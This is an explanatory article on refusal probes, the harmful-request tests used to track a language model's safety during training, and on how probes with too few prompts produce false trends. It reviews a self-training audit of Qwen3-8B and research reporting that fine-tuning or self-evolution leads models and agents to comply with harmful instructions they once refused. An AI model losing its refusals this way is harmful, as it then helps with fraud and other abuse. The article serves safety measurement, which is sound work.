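# Refusal tests that are too small: how they show false safety trends, and how repeated runs reveal them

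## What a refusal probe measures, and the ten-point drop that did not hold up

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines to do what a user has asked, usually because the request is harmful. For example, a user might ask for a convincing letter to use in a fraud, and the model answers that it cannot help. A model that has only learned to continue text from the web will continue a harmful request much as it would any other text, so developers train it to refuse afterwards, by showing it examples of good answers (instruction tuning) and by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Later training can unintentionally make the model refuse less often, for example when a company adapts a chat model to its own documents or a laboratory trains one further to improve its mathematics.

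Developers therefore measure refusals during training. A refusal probe is a fixed set of harmful requests that they give the model at several stages, counting how often it refuses each time. (Some researchers also use "probe" for a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, which is a different tool.) If the count falls, the developers can stop the run, add safety examples to the training data, or go back to an earlier version of the model. If the fall is only measurement noise, none of this is necessary.

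Each request in the set is called a prompt. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal one time and an answer the next. A careful tester therefore gives the model each prompt more than once, and each response is called a sample. A checkpoint is a saved state of the model during training, and checkpoint 0 is the model before the training under study begins. The refusal rate at a checkpoint is the share of samples that are refusals. For example, 50 prompts with four samples each give 200 samples per checkpoint, and if 150 of them are refusals, the rate is 75%. The refusal change is the rate at a later checkpoint minus the rate at checkpoint 0, so a negative number means fewer refusals. If the rate is 75% at checkpoint 0 and 70% at a later checkpoint, the refusal change is −5 percentage points.

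A refusal rate depends on both the model and the set of prompts. A model that refuses every request for a weapon may comply with half the requests for a nasty joke, so a probe made of joke requests will give a lower rate than one made of weapon requests. The rate also does not measure harm. A model can stop refusing and still produce nothing that would help a criminal, because it changes the subject or cannot do the task.

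### The study behind the drop

The ten-point drop comes from an audit of self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. A group of researchers posted the audit in August 2026 as a preprint, before peer review. They wanted to know which individual mathematics problems a model gains or loses the ability to solve during self-training, and how much of the apparent change is measurement error. They describe seven ways such measurements go wrong, and the sixth is using a refusal probe with too few prompts.

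The auditors trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with eight billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, in three rounds. In each round, the model attempted 256 mathematics problems several times each, a filter selected which attempts to keep, and the auditors fine-tuned the model on those, using at most one solution per problem. They saved the model before the first round and after each round, which gave four checkpoints, numbered 0 to 3.

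Two filters matter for the refusal probe. Under STaR, a method from 2022, the model made four attempts at each problem, and the auditors kept a solution only if it reached the known correct answer. Under majority-vote self-training, the model made eight attempts, and the most common answer counted as correct. The second filter is appealing because it needs no answer key, but it lets some errors through. On the two easier sets of problems, STaR kept 227 to 232 solutions per round and the majority vote kept 240 to 247. The majority answer was right about nine times in ten.

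The training was light, at roughly 270 update steps over three rounds. The auditors used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices beside them. They say this falls far short of the schedules used for the methods they examine, so their data cannot show what happens when small effects accumulate over a long run. All the substantive results also come from one family of models. The auditors characterised a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and measured how noisy its results were on the mathematics problems, but did not train it.

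All the training data was mathematics, so any change in refusals would be a side effect. The auditors added two small tests to look for side effects, the refusal probe and a 200-question general-knowledge quiz. These tests were a minor part of the study, and repeated runs of them cost about $2 of the roughly $3,171 spent on computation.

### Ten prompts, then fifty

Using a probe of ten prompts, the auditors found that the refusal rate fell by 10 points during STaR training. If real, this drop would matter for safety, because it would mean that a model can come to refuse less even when it is trained only on correct solutions that have nothing to do with harmful requests.

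The rate did not fall steadily but rose at some point along the way. The auditors take this as a sign of noise, and it is a reason for suspicion, since gradual erosion should lower the rate a little at each checkpoint. But real effects of training can also reverse. In the same study, accuracy under majority-vote self-training went from 55.0% to 58.6% to 60.5% and then down to 59.0%, measured on 1,163 problems with 128 samples each, which leaves little room for chance. An uneven path over ten prompts could therefore come from noise or from a real change that later reversed.

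The auditors took four samples per prompt in their later, larger probe, but they don't say how many they took in the ten-prompt version. Their released code and records may show the number. The ten-point drop is one fewer refusal out of ten if they sampled each prompt once, or four fewer out of forty if they sampled each prompt four times. In either case, one prompt is enough to produce the drop if the model refused it every time at checkpoint 0 and never at the end.

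The larger probe sampled 50 prompts four times each per checkpoint, and the auditors ran it three times on the same stored checkpoints. The refusal changes for STaR were as follows.

| Run of the 50-prompt probe | Refusal change under STaR | Range of true changes compatible with the reading |
|---|---|---|
| First | −5.0 points | none available |
| Second | −1.0 points | −8.5 to +6.5 points |
| Third | −0.5 points | −6.8 to +5.8 points |

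The first run has no range because the auditors logged only its totals per checkpoint, and a range requires the individual responses.

None of the three readings comes near ten points, and the two ranges stop short of a ten-point fall, though not by much. All three readings are below zero, so a small real decline remains possible. The auditors write that the effect disappears at 50 prompts, which is a little more than these figures support. A fall of ten points did not reappear, but the data do not establish a change of zero, and 50 prompts are themselves too few to detect a ten-point change reliably, as the later section on sizing works out. (Under majority-vote self-training one of the three runs did show a large fall, which the section on replicates takes up.)

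If the ten prompts were not among the fifty, the two probes differ in content as well as size. The model's refusal rate could really change on ten requests near the edge of what it will refuse, while staying the same on fifty others. Comparing the two probes therefore does not isolate the effect of the number of prompts. The three runs of the 50-prompt probe are better evidence because they use the same prompts and checkpoints and differ only in the responses the model happened to generate.

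### Why the drop was easy to believe

The drop was unsurprising because two earlier papers had reported that fine-tuning or self-training weakens safety. The auditors cite both as findings that the ten-prompt result seemed to corroborate. If the drop had been surprising, someone would probably have asked right away whether ten prompts were enough to show it.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmfulness rate was the share of responses that scored 5. To reduce randomness, they set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose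 the most probable next word.

They tried three kinds of training data. Ten explicitly harmful examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction, for less than $0.20. Ten examples with no toxic content that taught the model to put obedience first had much the same effect on both models. Ordinary datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, which people use to make models more helpful, also weakened safety, but less.

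The result on ordinary datasets made the ten-point drop plausible. To explain that result, Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its earlier safety training as it learns new material, or that training for helpfulness may work against training for harmlessness. Both explanations could apply to a model trained for three rounds to answer mathematics problems.

In the two deliberate attacks in that paper, the model went from refusing most of 330 instructions to following nearly all of them, a change too large for sampling noise to plausibly explain. The effect is smaller for the ordinary datasets, so the size of the test set matters more there. With 330 instructions, one response changes the harmfulness rate by 0.3 percentage points, whereas with ten prompts sampled once each, one response changes the refusal rate by ten points.

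The other paper, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the subject of the audit. It studied self-evolving agents, which are systems built around a language model that change themselves through experience. Such an agent may retrain its own model, store memories, write new tools or rearrange its workflow, and the researchers looked for loss of safety from each kind of change. For self-training, they compared models that other groups had already trained with the models those groups started from. These included Absolute-Zero, in which a single model sets itself coding tasks and solves them, and AgentGen, which trains on planning tasks in model-generated environments.

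Every model that had trained on data it generated itself scored worse on safety afterwards. The public benchmarks used included HarmBench and SALAD-Bench for harmful requests, RedCode-Gen for dangerous code, and HEx-PHI, which Qi and colleagues had built from their 330 instructions. Noise should push some models up and others down, so a decline in all of them on several separate tests is much harder to attribute to noise than one reading on one probe. The researchers also examined SEAgent, which operates a computer and picks its training tasks based on its recent failures. It refused explicitly harmful instructions before self-training but carried them out afterwards.

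Shao and colleagues also tracked the decline over time, and this part of their work is the closest published work to a refusal probe run across checkpoints. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models with Absolute-Zero for 200 steps and measured the share of safe responses on HarmBench every ten steps. The share trended downwards, and they conclude that each step of self-improvement contributes to a gradual erosion of safety. The trend is good evidence of a decline over the whole run but weaker evidence about single steps, because the plotted curves are smoothed, which removes the fluctuations that would show how noisy each measurement was.

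The most striking refusal figure in that paper comes from giving a model notes, not from self-training. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on software problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. When the researchers gave the model these notes, its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its weights had not changed. (The percentages would fit a test of 160 requests, with 159 refusals before and 87 after.) The rate of successful attacks rose far less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. If no response counts as both a refusal and a successful attack, about a quarter of the responses with the notes were neither, which shows how poorly a refusal rate can measure harm.

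One experiment in the paper has the same weakness as the ten-prompt probe. To see how an agent's behaviour changes as its memory fills, the researchers simulated 100 rounds of customer service and used ten test queries to measure the rate of unsafe responses every ten rounds. They acknowledge that the simulation does not scale well enough to show statistical significance, and they base their main claim about memory on a separate set of 40 hand-made cases. The declines on the larger benchmarks do not depend on the simulation.

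The audit does not refute either paper, because the experiments differed in several ways. Qi and colleagues updated all the weights of Llama-2 and used general instruction data for their harmless case, whereas the auditors trained small added matrices on mathematics. Absolute-Zero started from an older generation of Qwen models and learned from coding tasks it set itself. The auditors counted responses that contained a typical refusal phrase, while Qi and colleagues had a judge rate how harmful each response was. Self-training could erode safety in Absolute-Zero but barely change refusals in a lightly trained Qwen3-8B, so all three sets of results could be correct. The auditors do not say whether self-training caused any loss of refusals in their own model.

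The earlier papers are a reason to expect some fall in refusals when a model trains on its own output, but they do not make a test of ten prompts more informative. A reader who takes the ten-point drop as confirmation will count three independent findings of safety loss when the evidence supports two, and will accept an effect size for Qwen3-8B that the larger probe did not reproduce.

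## How an unchanged model can appear to refuse less

When a tester runs a refusal probe twice on a frozen model, meaning one that isn't trained between the runs, any change in its refusal rate is measurement error. If that rate often appears to drop ten percentage points on a ten-prompt probe, then a ten-point drop after training is weak evidence that the training did anything.

### One changed answer out of ten

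With ten prompts and one sample each, the measured refusal rate can change only in steps of 10 points. If the true rate falls by three points, the measured rate either stays the same or moves by at least ten. Taking four samples per prompt reduces the steps to 2.5 points, and the larger probe's 200 samples reduce them to half a point.

If an unchanged model refuses each of ten prompts with probability 0.87, independently of its other responses, the number of refusals follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 87% of the time. The probability of exactly k refusals is C(10, k) × 0.87^k × 0.13^(10−k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of ten. For nine refusals, this is 10 × 0.87^9 × 0.13, or 37.1%.

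If the tester takes two readings, the chance that both show nine refusals is 37.1% squared, or 13.8%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Refusals out of ten | Chance in one reading | Chance that both readings show this number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.8% | 6.2% |
| 9 | 37.1% | 13.8% |
| 8 | 25.0% | 6.2% |
| 7 | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| 6 or fewer | 3.1% | 0.1% |

The last column adds up to about 27%, which is how often the two readings match. In the other 73% of comparisons, either reading is equally likely to be the lower one, because the model is the same both times. The second reading is therefore lower in about 36% of comparisons, always by at least ten points. In about 15% of comparisons, it is lower by 20 points or more. These percentages are calculated from the assumptions above, not measured on a real model.

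The 0.87 is also an inference. *Phantom Gains*, the audit by Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), reports naive standard errors of 0.032 to 0.035 for its 50-prompt probe. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, and these are naive because they treat all 200 samples as independent. The standard error of a change between two readings of 200 samples each is √(2p(1−p)/200), where p is the refusal rate. This is 0.032 to 0.035 when p is between about 0.86 and 0.88. A rate near 0.13 would also fit and would give the same 36%.

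The model's refusal rate on the ten prompts may have differed from its rate on the fifty, but this would not change the result much. The chance of an apparent drop is 27% if the model refuses 95% of the time and 40% if it refuses 70% of the time. The number of samples matters more. With four independent samples of each prompt, the chance of a drop of at least ten points is about 12%.

Real prompts also differ in how consistently a model refuses them. It refuses most of them nearly every time and a few only some of the time, and only those few add noise. For example, a model might always refuse eight of the ten prompts and refuse each of the other two 35% of the time, which again averages 0.87. A second reading is then lower than the first in 30% of comparisons. If the model always refuses eight, never refuses one and refuses the last 70% of the time, the second reading is lower in 21% of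 comparisons. Uneven prompts therefore make a false drop less common, but one in five comparisons is still far too many for a safety alarm.

Assuming that responses are independent can also understate the uncertainty. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) uses the same binomial model to estimate how often a model gives an unsafe response, but warns that server conditions may make repeated responses resemble one another.

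### Picking the worst checkpoint

So far the tester has compared two readings chosen in advance. A training run produces more than two, and anyone looking at a plot of them will notice the lowest. Choosing that one adds a bias, because the lowest of several noisy readings is usually below the true value.

If the noise is roughly normal (bell-shaped), the lowest of three later readings is on average 0.85 standard errors below the true rate. The reading at checkpoint 0 on average equals the true rate. A tester who always reports the worst of three later checkpoints will therefore report an average drop of 0.85 standard errors of a single reading, even if the model never changes.

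With ten prompts and a refusal rate of 0.87, the standard error of a single reading is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 10), or 10.6 points. Even if the model does not change, the lowest of three later checkpoints will read nine points below checkpoint 0 on average, almost as much as the ten-point drop that Xu and colleagues report. They describe the drop as "across checkpoints", which could mean a comparison with the last checkpoint or with the lowest. Noise alone produces a drop of at least ten points in 36% of runs if the comparison is with the last checkpoint, and in about 62% if it is with the lowest.

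The reading at checkpoint 0 deserves as much suspicion as the later ones, because every refusal change is calculated by subtracting it. In about one run in four, the frozen model happens to refuse all ten prompts at checkpoint 0. Its later readings still average 87%, so it appears to have lost 13 points, on average, at each later checkpoint. In 42% of the runs that start this way, all three later readings are below the first. A reader may take the three drops as separate confirmations of a decline, although all of them are measured from the same unusually high first reading.

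The starting score was unstable in one branch of the same study. When the auditors repeated their 200-question general-knowledge quiz on the untrained model, its score ranged from 55.0% to 64.5%. A comparison that starts from 55.0% can show a 9.5-point improvement even if the model has learned nothing.

Comparing the highest reading with the lowest is riskier still. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the refusal rates of four models on 100 harmful prompts. To find out how much of the gap could be noise, they simulated four identical models 20,000 times. The highest and lowest rates typically differed by 8 points, and in 95% of simulations the gap was between 2 and 16 points. Four checkpoints of a frozen model would show the same gaps, because they are identical too. With ten prompts and a refusal rate of 0.87, the average gap would be about 21 points.

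Zhang and colleagues adopted this check after comparing two such gaps directly and drawing a conclusion that the noise was too large to support. They also refined it to account for all four models answering the same prompts, by giving each prompt its own difficulty in the simulation. On prompts disguised with look-alike characters, this reduced the typical gap between identical models from 5 points to 4. This is the same modest correction for uneven prompts as in the ten-prompt example.

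### What an uneven path shows

Xu and colleagues call the uneven path of the ten-prompt probe "the signature of noise", and their argument is basically sound. Because the model is frozen, its four readings are equally likely to come in any order. Four different numbers can be ordered in 24 ways, and the rate falls at every step in only one of them. Ignoring ties, noise therefore produces a steady fall 1 time in 24 and an uneven path the other 23 times.

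With ten prompts, an uneven path is only weak evidence of noise, because a real decline would usually look uneven too. If a model's true refusal rate falls in equal steps from 90% to 80% over four checkpoints, and each of ten prompts is sampled once at each checkpoint, the measured rate still rises at least once in 74% of runs. For an unchanged model with a refusal rate of 87%, it rises at least once in 85% of runs.

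Even this small shift nearly disappears once the reader knows that the last reading was ten points below the first. Among runs with exactly that drop, the refusal rate rises at some point in 73% of cases if the model is frozen and in 76% if it is really declining. So if the reported drop compares the last checkpoint with the first, the uneven path is almost no evidence about whether the decline was real.

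A fall at every step would be more informative, because it is about five times as common for the declining model as for the frozen one. But with ten prompts, readings tie so often that even the declining model shows this pattern in only 2% of runs. A tester who waits for it would miss nearly every decline of this size.

### Why temperature zero does not remove the noise

Models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting Qi and colleagues used. This setting, called greedy decoding, should in theory produce the same answer every time.

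Xu and colleagues tested this on the untrained Qwen3-8B. The model answered 200 mathematics problems twice at temperature 0, and they counted how many verdicts changed between right and wrong. With 64 requests in progress at once, 16 verdicts changed (8.0%). When they sent the requests one at a time, 4 changed (2.0%). The number of problems with a different final answer fell from 25 to 5.

The difference between the two conditions points to batching. A server processes many requests together, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the last digits of the result. This rarely matters, but when two candidate words are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards follows from that word. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes an analysis from the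 company Thinking Machines Lab, which attributes most of the variation to changes in server load, which a customer cannot control, and therefore in batch size. Xu and colleagues suggest batching as one possible source of the remaining 2%.

In one of their examples, the model received the same geometry problem twice, at temperature 0 and with the same random seed (the number that starts a computer's random choices). The two solutions were identical for 1,523 characters, then diverged mid-sentence. One reached the correct answer in 840 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the other took 1,595 tokens and got it wrong. In a test with one answer per problem, this would look like a lost ability, although the model had not changed.

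The changes were far more common on problems the model could only sometimes solve. Of the audit's 1,163 such problems, 18.9% changed between right and wrong when the auditors judged each by a single greedy answer. When they took 128 samples per problem and counted only clear shifts in the success rate, 0.8% changed.

Refusal tests at temperature 0 may vary less between runs than mathematics tests, because the first few words often settle whether a response is a refusal, while an error anywhere in a long derivation can make the answer wrong. Batching alone also seems to flip few refusals. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, checked the changed responses by hand and estimated the rate at about 0.16% for three small models. If refusals did flip as often as the mathematics verdicts, and equally often in each direction, an unchanged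 model's refusal rate on ten prompts would appear to fall by at least ten percentage points in about 24% of comparisons with parallel requests, and in about 9% with requests sent one at a time.

Temperature 0 has another drawback, even on a perfectly repeatable server. If training lowers the probability of a refusing first word from 51% to 49% on one prompt, the response at temperature 0 can change from a refusal to full compliance. On a ten-prompt probe, this counts as a ten-point drop in the refusal rate. Many samples at a higher temperature would show that the refusal rate for that one prompt had fallen by only about two points. Broadwater points out that a single response at temperature 0 also hides unreliable refusals, because a model that refuses once but sometimes complies when asked again gets the same score as one that refuses reliably.

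### How often refusals flip between samples

The calculations above depend on how many prompts a model responds to inconsistently. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this for four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B from the audit. He gave each model 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each, for 70,080 responses in total. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. He counted a prompt as flipping if its five responses at one temperature did not all get the same label.

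| Model | Prompts that flip at temperature 0 | Prompts that flip at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Average | 7.8% | 19.4% |

Qwen3-8B had the smallest proportional gain in consistency from a lower temperature. At temperature 1.0 it was inconsistent on 18.4% of prompts, so ten random prompts from Larsen's set would include about two of these. This is close to the example above, where two of ten prompts are unstable and a false drop appears in 30% of comparisons. The match is rough because a prompt on which one response in five differs adds less noise than one the model refuses 35% of the time.

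The flip rates are also somewhat too high for a probe that only distinguishes refusals from other responses, since some of the flips are between refusal and partial compliance. Across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, an average of 24.9% of prompts flipped when Larsen used three labels. The average fell to 17.8% when he counted partial compliance as compliance and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal.

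How much a model's responses vary between runs depends heavily on the kind of request. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. By this standard, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Two ten-prompt probes can therefore differ greatly in noise. The auditors deliberately wrote mild requests for their larger probe, so more of those requests may have been near the edge of what the model refuses. However, the study gives no flip rate for individual prompts.

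The judge caused some of the flips. Larsen looked at prompts whose five responses at temperature 0 were identical, character for character. The judge gave mixed labels for 9 of 154 such prompts with Qwen 2.5 and for 1 of 643 with Llama, so at least 9 of the 81 flips for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0 were judge errors. He could not run this check for Qwen3-8B. The auditors avoided this noise by searching for typical refusal phrases, a fixed rule that always gives the same text the same label.

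Even with 100 prompts per condition, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests changed by 1 to 6 points when Zhang and colleagues reran a condition.

### What fixing the reasoning changes

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so chance can affect the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested how much the reasoning affects refusals in four such models, again including Qwen3-8B. For each of 2,446 prompts, a model wrote five separate reasoning traces, then five answers for each trace. A judge scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

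They compared how much scores varied across all answers to a prompt with how much they varied across answers that shared the same reasoning trace. For Qwen3-8B, the average standard deviation fell from 0.105 to 0.065. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, it fell from 0.045 to 0.003, so the model's answer was almost certain once its reasoning was complete.

Part of this fall comes from the grouping itself. When scores are divided into groups of equal size, the average standard deviation within the groups can never be larger than that of the whole set, and it is usually smaller even if the division is random. The result for Qwen3-8B is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but this effect can't easily explain the near-zero figure for GPT-OSS-20B.

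Individual prompts give clearer evidence. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote five reasoning traces for a prompt requesting instruction in identity theft. Over ten answers per trace, three traces always led to refusal and two always led to full compliance. If the trace had no influence, each one would have led to a mix of refusals and compliance. For some prompts, the opening sentence of the reasoning was enough to change the outcome. The model refused in all 15 completions when the reasoning began by noting that someone was asking how to commit the crime, but the average score was 0.98 when it began with the question of how someone might commit it.

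For a prompt like this, chance variation early in the model's reasoning effectively determines the rest of the response. A tester who stores one reasoning trace per prompt and resamples only the final answer will get very consistent but misleading results, because a new trace could reverse the outcome. Reusing the traces from checkpoint 0 at later checkpoints doesn't solve the problem, because training may change how the model reasons about a harmful request, and the old traces would hide that change. Each sample in a refusal probe therefore needs a new reasoning trace, even though this makes the results noisier.

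## Building the probe: prompts, scoring and running conditions

A refusal probe consists of a set of requests, a rule for deciding which responses are refusals, and the settings under which the model runs. A poor choice of any of these can make refusals appear to change when they haven't, or hide a real change, and taking more samples corrects few of these errors.

### Choosing the prompts

Xu and colleagues' larger probe contains 50 requests in nine categories: fraud, violence, harassment, child safety, cyber-intrusion, hate, self-harm, regulated goods and misinformation. Each category has five or six requests, which account for only 20 or 24 of the 200 samples per checkpoint.

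The auditors wanted to provoke refusals without obtaining anything usable, so these mild requests are for a general outline of a harmful action, not the means to carry it out. This made the probe safe to release, but it also limits what the results can show, because a model might answer more mild requests after training and still refuse every dangerous one.

The requests also need to differ from one another. If a tester words each of ten requests in five ways, the probe has 50 prompts, but the model will probably respond to the five wordings similarly, so the result is nearly as uncertain as that of a ten-prompt probe. Near-duplicates also give some topics extra weight, often unintentionally. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reports that AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful instructions, contains 24 slight variations of a single request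 for help building a bomb. If training changed how a model responds to that request, its refusal rate on AdvBench could move by 4.6 percentage points, whereas a change on one unique instruction moves it by 0.2.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured the repetition more generally. They compared every pair of prompts within a set and counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a threshold. Over 45% of AdvBench was duplicated at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% at 0.99, where prompts are almost exact copies. There is no standard threshold, so they ran the same comparison on equally large samples of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. At 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench was duplicated, against about 6% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench, another common set of harmful requests, had much less duplication, with 16% against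 3.5% of the mathematics problems in a sample of the same size.

Wording affects whether a model refuses, so similar prompts are not completely redundant. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) rewrote 440 harmful instructions in 20 ways and gave them to eight models. Adding technical terms increased the share of requests fulfilled by 8 to 19 percentage points. Turning the instruction into a question changed that share by between −13 and +2 points, depending on the model. A few rewordings can therefore be useful in a large probe, but a tester should count them as variants of one request. The wording must also stay identical from one checkpoint to the next.

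### Prompts near the edge of refusal

A prompt that a model refuses almost every time can only reveal a large drop in the model's tendency to refuse. The odds of refusal are the probability of a refusal divided by the probability of any other response. The table shows what happens to four prompts if training halves these odds on each.

| Refusal probability before training | Refusal probability after training | Change |
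|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.8% | −0.1 points |
| 99% | 98.0% | −1.0 points |
| 87% | 77.0% | −10.0 points |
| 50% | 33.3% | −16.7 points |

Four samples of each prompt are too few to reveal the change in the top two rows. Borderline prompts are noisier, but their refusal rates also shift more, which outweighs the extra noise. If p is the refusal probability, a small shift in the odds changes it by an amount proportional to p(1−p), while the noise in one sample is √(p(1−p)). The number of samples needed to detect the shift is therefore proportional to 1/(p(1−p)). A prompt that the model refuses 99% of the time needs about 25 times as many samples as one it refuses half the time. This calculation assumes that training shifts the odds equally on every prompt, which real training may not do.

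A probe still needs some firmly refused prompts, because a drop in refusals on those would be the most alarming result. Prompts that a model already answers are less useful, since its refusal rate on them can't fall much further. The 56 models that Xie and colleagues tested fulfilled, on average, only 9% to 11% of requests involving harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, but most readily gave legal advice.

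To find borderline prompts, a tester can try many candidates on the untrained model and keep those that draw mixed responses. Xu and colleagues built their set of 1,163 mathematics problems in a similar way, from 10,999 candidates that the model attempted eight times each. They warn that the number of lost problems in this set is not a forgetting rate for ordinary mathematics. Likewise, a ten-point fall in the refusal rate on requests chosen for being borderline does not imply an equal fall in normal use, or even on a typical set of harmful requests.

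The trial samples should not be reused as the reading at checkpoint 0. Suppose a tester keeps only prompts that the model refused in all four trial samples. A prompt with a true refusal probability of 87% passes this filter 57% of the time. If the tester reuses the trial samples, that prompt's refusal rate at checkpoint 0 is 100%, which creates a false drop later, as any unusually high first reading does. Generating new samples for checkpoint 0 removes this error.

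The tester also has to decide which requests the model ought to refuse. Xie and colleagues found that earlier versions of OpenAI's GPT models rejected most requests for advice on adult topics, while GPT-4o fulfilled most of them. The rules OpenAI published in May 2024 permit such conversations, so the drop in refusals matched the company's policy. A probe that includes this category would mix intended changes with safety erosion.

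### How few prompts a category score rests on

Public sets are larger than the auditors' probe, but their categories can still be small.

| Set | Prompts | Categories | Prompts per category | Largest effect of one prompt on its category's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of Xu and colleagues | 50 | 9 | 5 or 6 | 17 or 20 points |
| HEx-PHI, from Qi and colleagues | 330 | 11 | 30 | 3.3 points |
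| SORRY-Bench, from Xie and colleagues | 440 | 44 | 10 | 10 points |

SORRY-Bench is the largest of the three, but it also has the most categories, 44, with ten prompts in each. Xie and colleagues took one response per prompt, so each category score for a model rests on ten responses. If a model refuses 87% of the time in every category and its responses are independent, a second run of the same model will show a lower rate in about 16 of the 44 categories, and a rate at least 20 percentage points lower in six or seven of them. Anyone checking the category scores for erosion could mistake these drops for a real decline.

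Including the same number of prompts in each category prevents the overall refusal rate from mostly reflecting the common topics. When Xie and colleagues sorted ten earlier datasets into their 44 topics, they found over three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm. With such a mixture, a model could stop refusing self-harm requests with little effect on the overall rate. For a probe of 50 prompts, the practical course is to balance the topics but report only the overall change, and to treat a striking result in one category as a reason to write more prompts for it.

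### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Xu and colleagues count a response as a refusal if a typical refusal phrase appears in its first 400 characters, or roughly the first 70 words. They chose the limit so that a response that complies and then adds a disclaimer does not count as a refusal. The rule takes little effort to apply and is consistent, but it depends on how the response begins and does not measure whether the response helps.

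Xie and colleagues instead define refusal by content. A response counts as fulfilment if it contains substantial material that directly helps with the request, even if it also apologises. Everything else counts as refusal. The two definitions give different results for several common kinds of response.

| Response | Refusal phrase in the first 400 characters | Substantial help with the request |
|---|---|---|
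| Apologises and declines | Refusal | Refusal |
| Changes the subject without a refusal phrase | Compliance | Refusal |
| Apologises, then does what the user asked | Refusal | Compliance |
| Agrees, but provides nothing of use | Compliance | Refusal |
| Gives a long answer with a disclaimer at the end | Compliance | Compliance |

The auditors acknowledge the error in the second row. If training taught the model to deflect harmful requests politely instead of declining them, their probe would show a loss of refusals, and they did not check for this. The 400-character limit also fails on short answers. A nasty joke and the disclaimer after it may both fit within the limit, so the answer would be scored as a refusal because of the disclaimer.

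To compare ways of scoring, Xie and colleagues labelled 7,040 responses by hand and tested automated graders on 4,400 of them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, so 100% is perfect agreement and 0% is what guessing would achieve. About 70% of the responses were refusals, so a grader that called everything a refusal would match the human labels about 70% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

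| Grader | Agreement with human labels (kappa) | Time to grade 440 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 37.3% | almost none |
| Llama 3 8B, with instructions only | 39.0% | 12 seconds |
| GPT-4o, with instructions only | 78.9% | 260 seconds |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on human labels | 81.0% | 11 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on human labels | 83.8% | 112 seconds |

If a grader finds the same share of refusals as the human labellers, a kappa of 37.3% means about 73% of its labels match theirs, and a kappa of 81.0% means about 92%. The phrase search is therefore barely better than labelling every response a refusal.

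This comparison probably understates how well the auditors' rule works. Half of the hand-labelled responses answered reworded requests, some in other languages or in code, where a search for English phrases is bound to work poorly. The comparison also used a different phrase search, one without the auditors' limit. The fine-tuned graders had an advantage because they were trained on other responses to the same 440 instructions, and they might do worse on new requests. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a tester should not rely on refusal phrases alone.

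Model-based graders also make mistakes. When Xie and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to reason step by step before its verdict, its kappa fell to −50.8%, because it often reacted to the harmful request and declined to grade the response. Feng, Zang and colleagues found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) that refusal wording can lead safety classifiers to judge a harmful response harmless. A model-based grader can make the same mistake as a phrase search, so its labels should also be checked by hand.

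### Steady errors and errors that drift

A probe measures a change between two checkpoints, so an imperfect rule can still give a usable result if its errors stay the same. Let r be the true refusal rate, b the share of real refusals that the rule misses, and a the share of other responses that it wrongly counts as refusals. The measured rate is r(1−b) + (1−r)a. If a and b are equal at both checkpoints, subtracting one reading from the other gives

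measured change = (1 − a − b) × true change.

For example, if a rule misses 10% of refusals and wrongly counts 5% of other responses as refusals, a true fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 80% appears as a fall from 81.5% to 73%. Both readings are several points too low, but the measured fall of 8.5 points is close to the true fall of 10. A steady error makes a real change look somewhat smaller, but it cannot make a change appear when the true rate has stayed the same.

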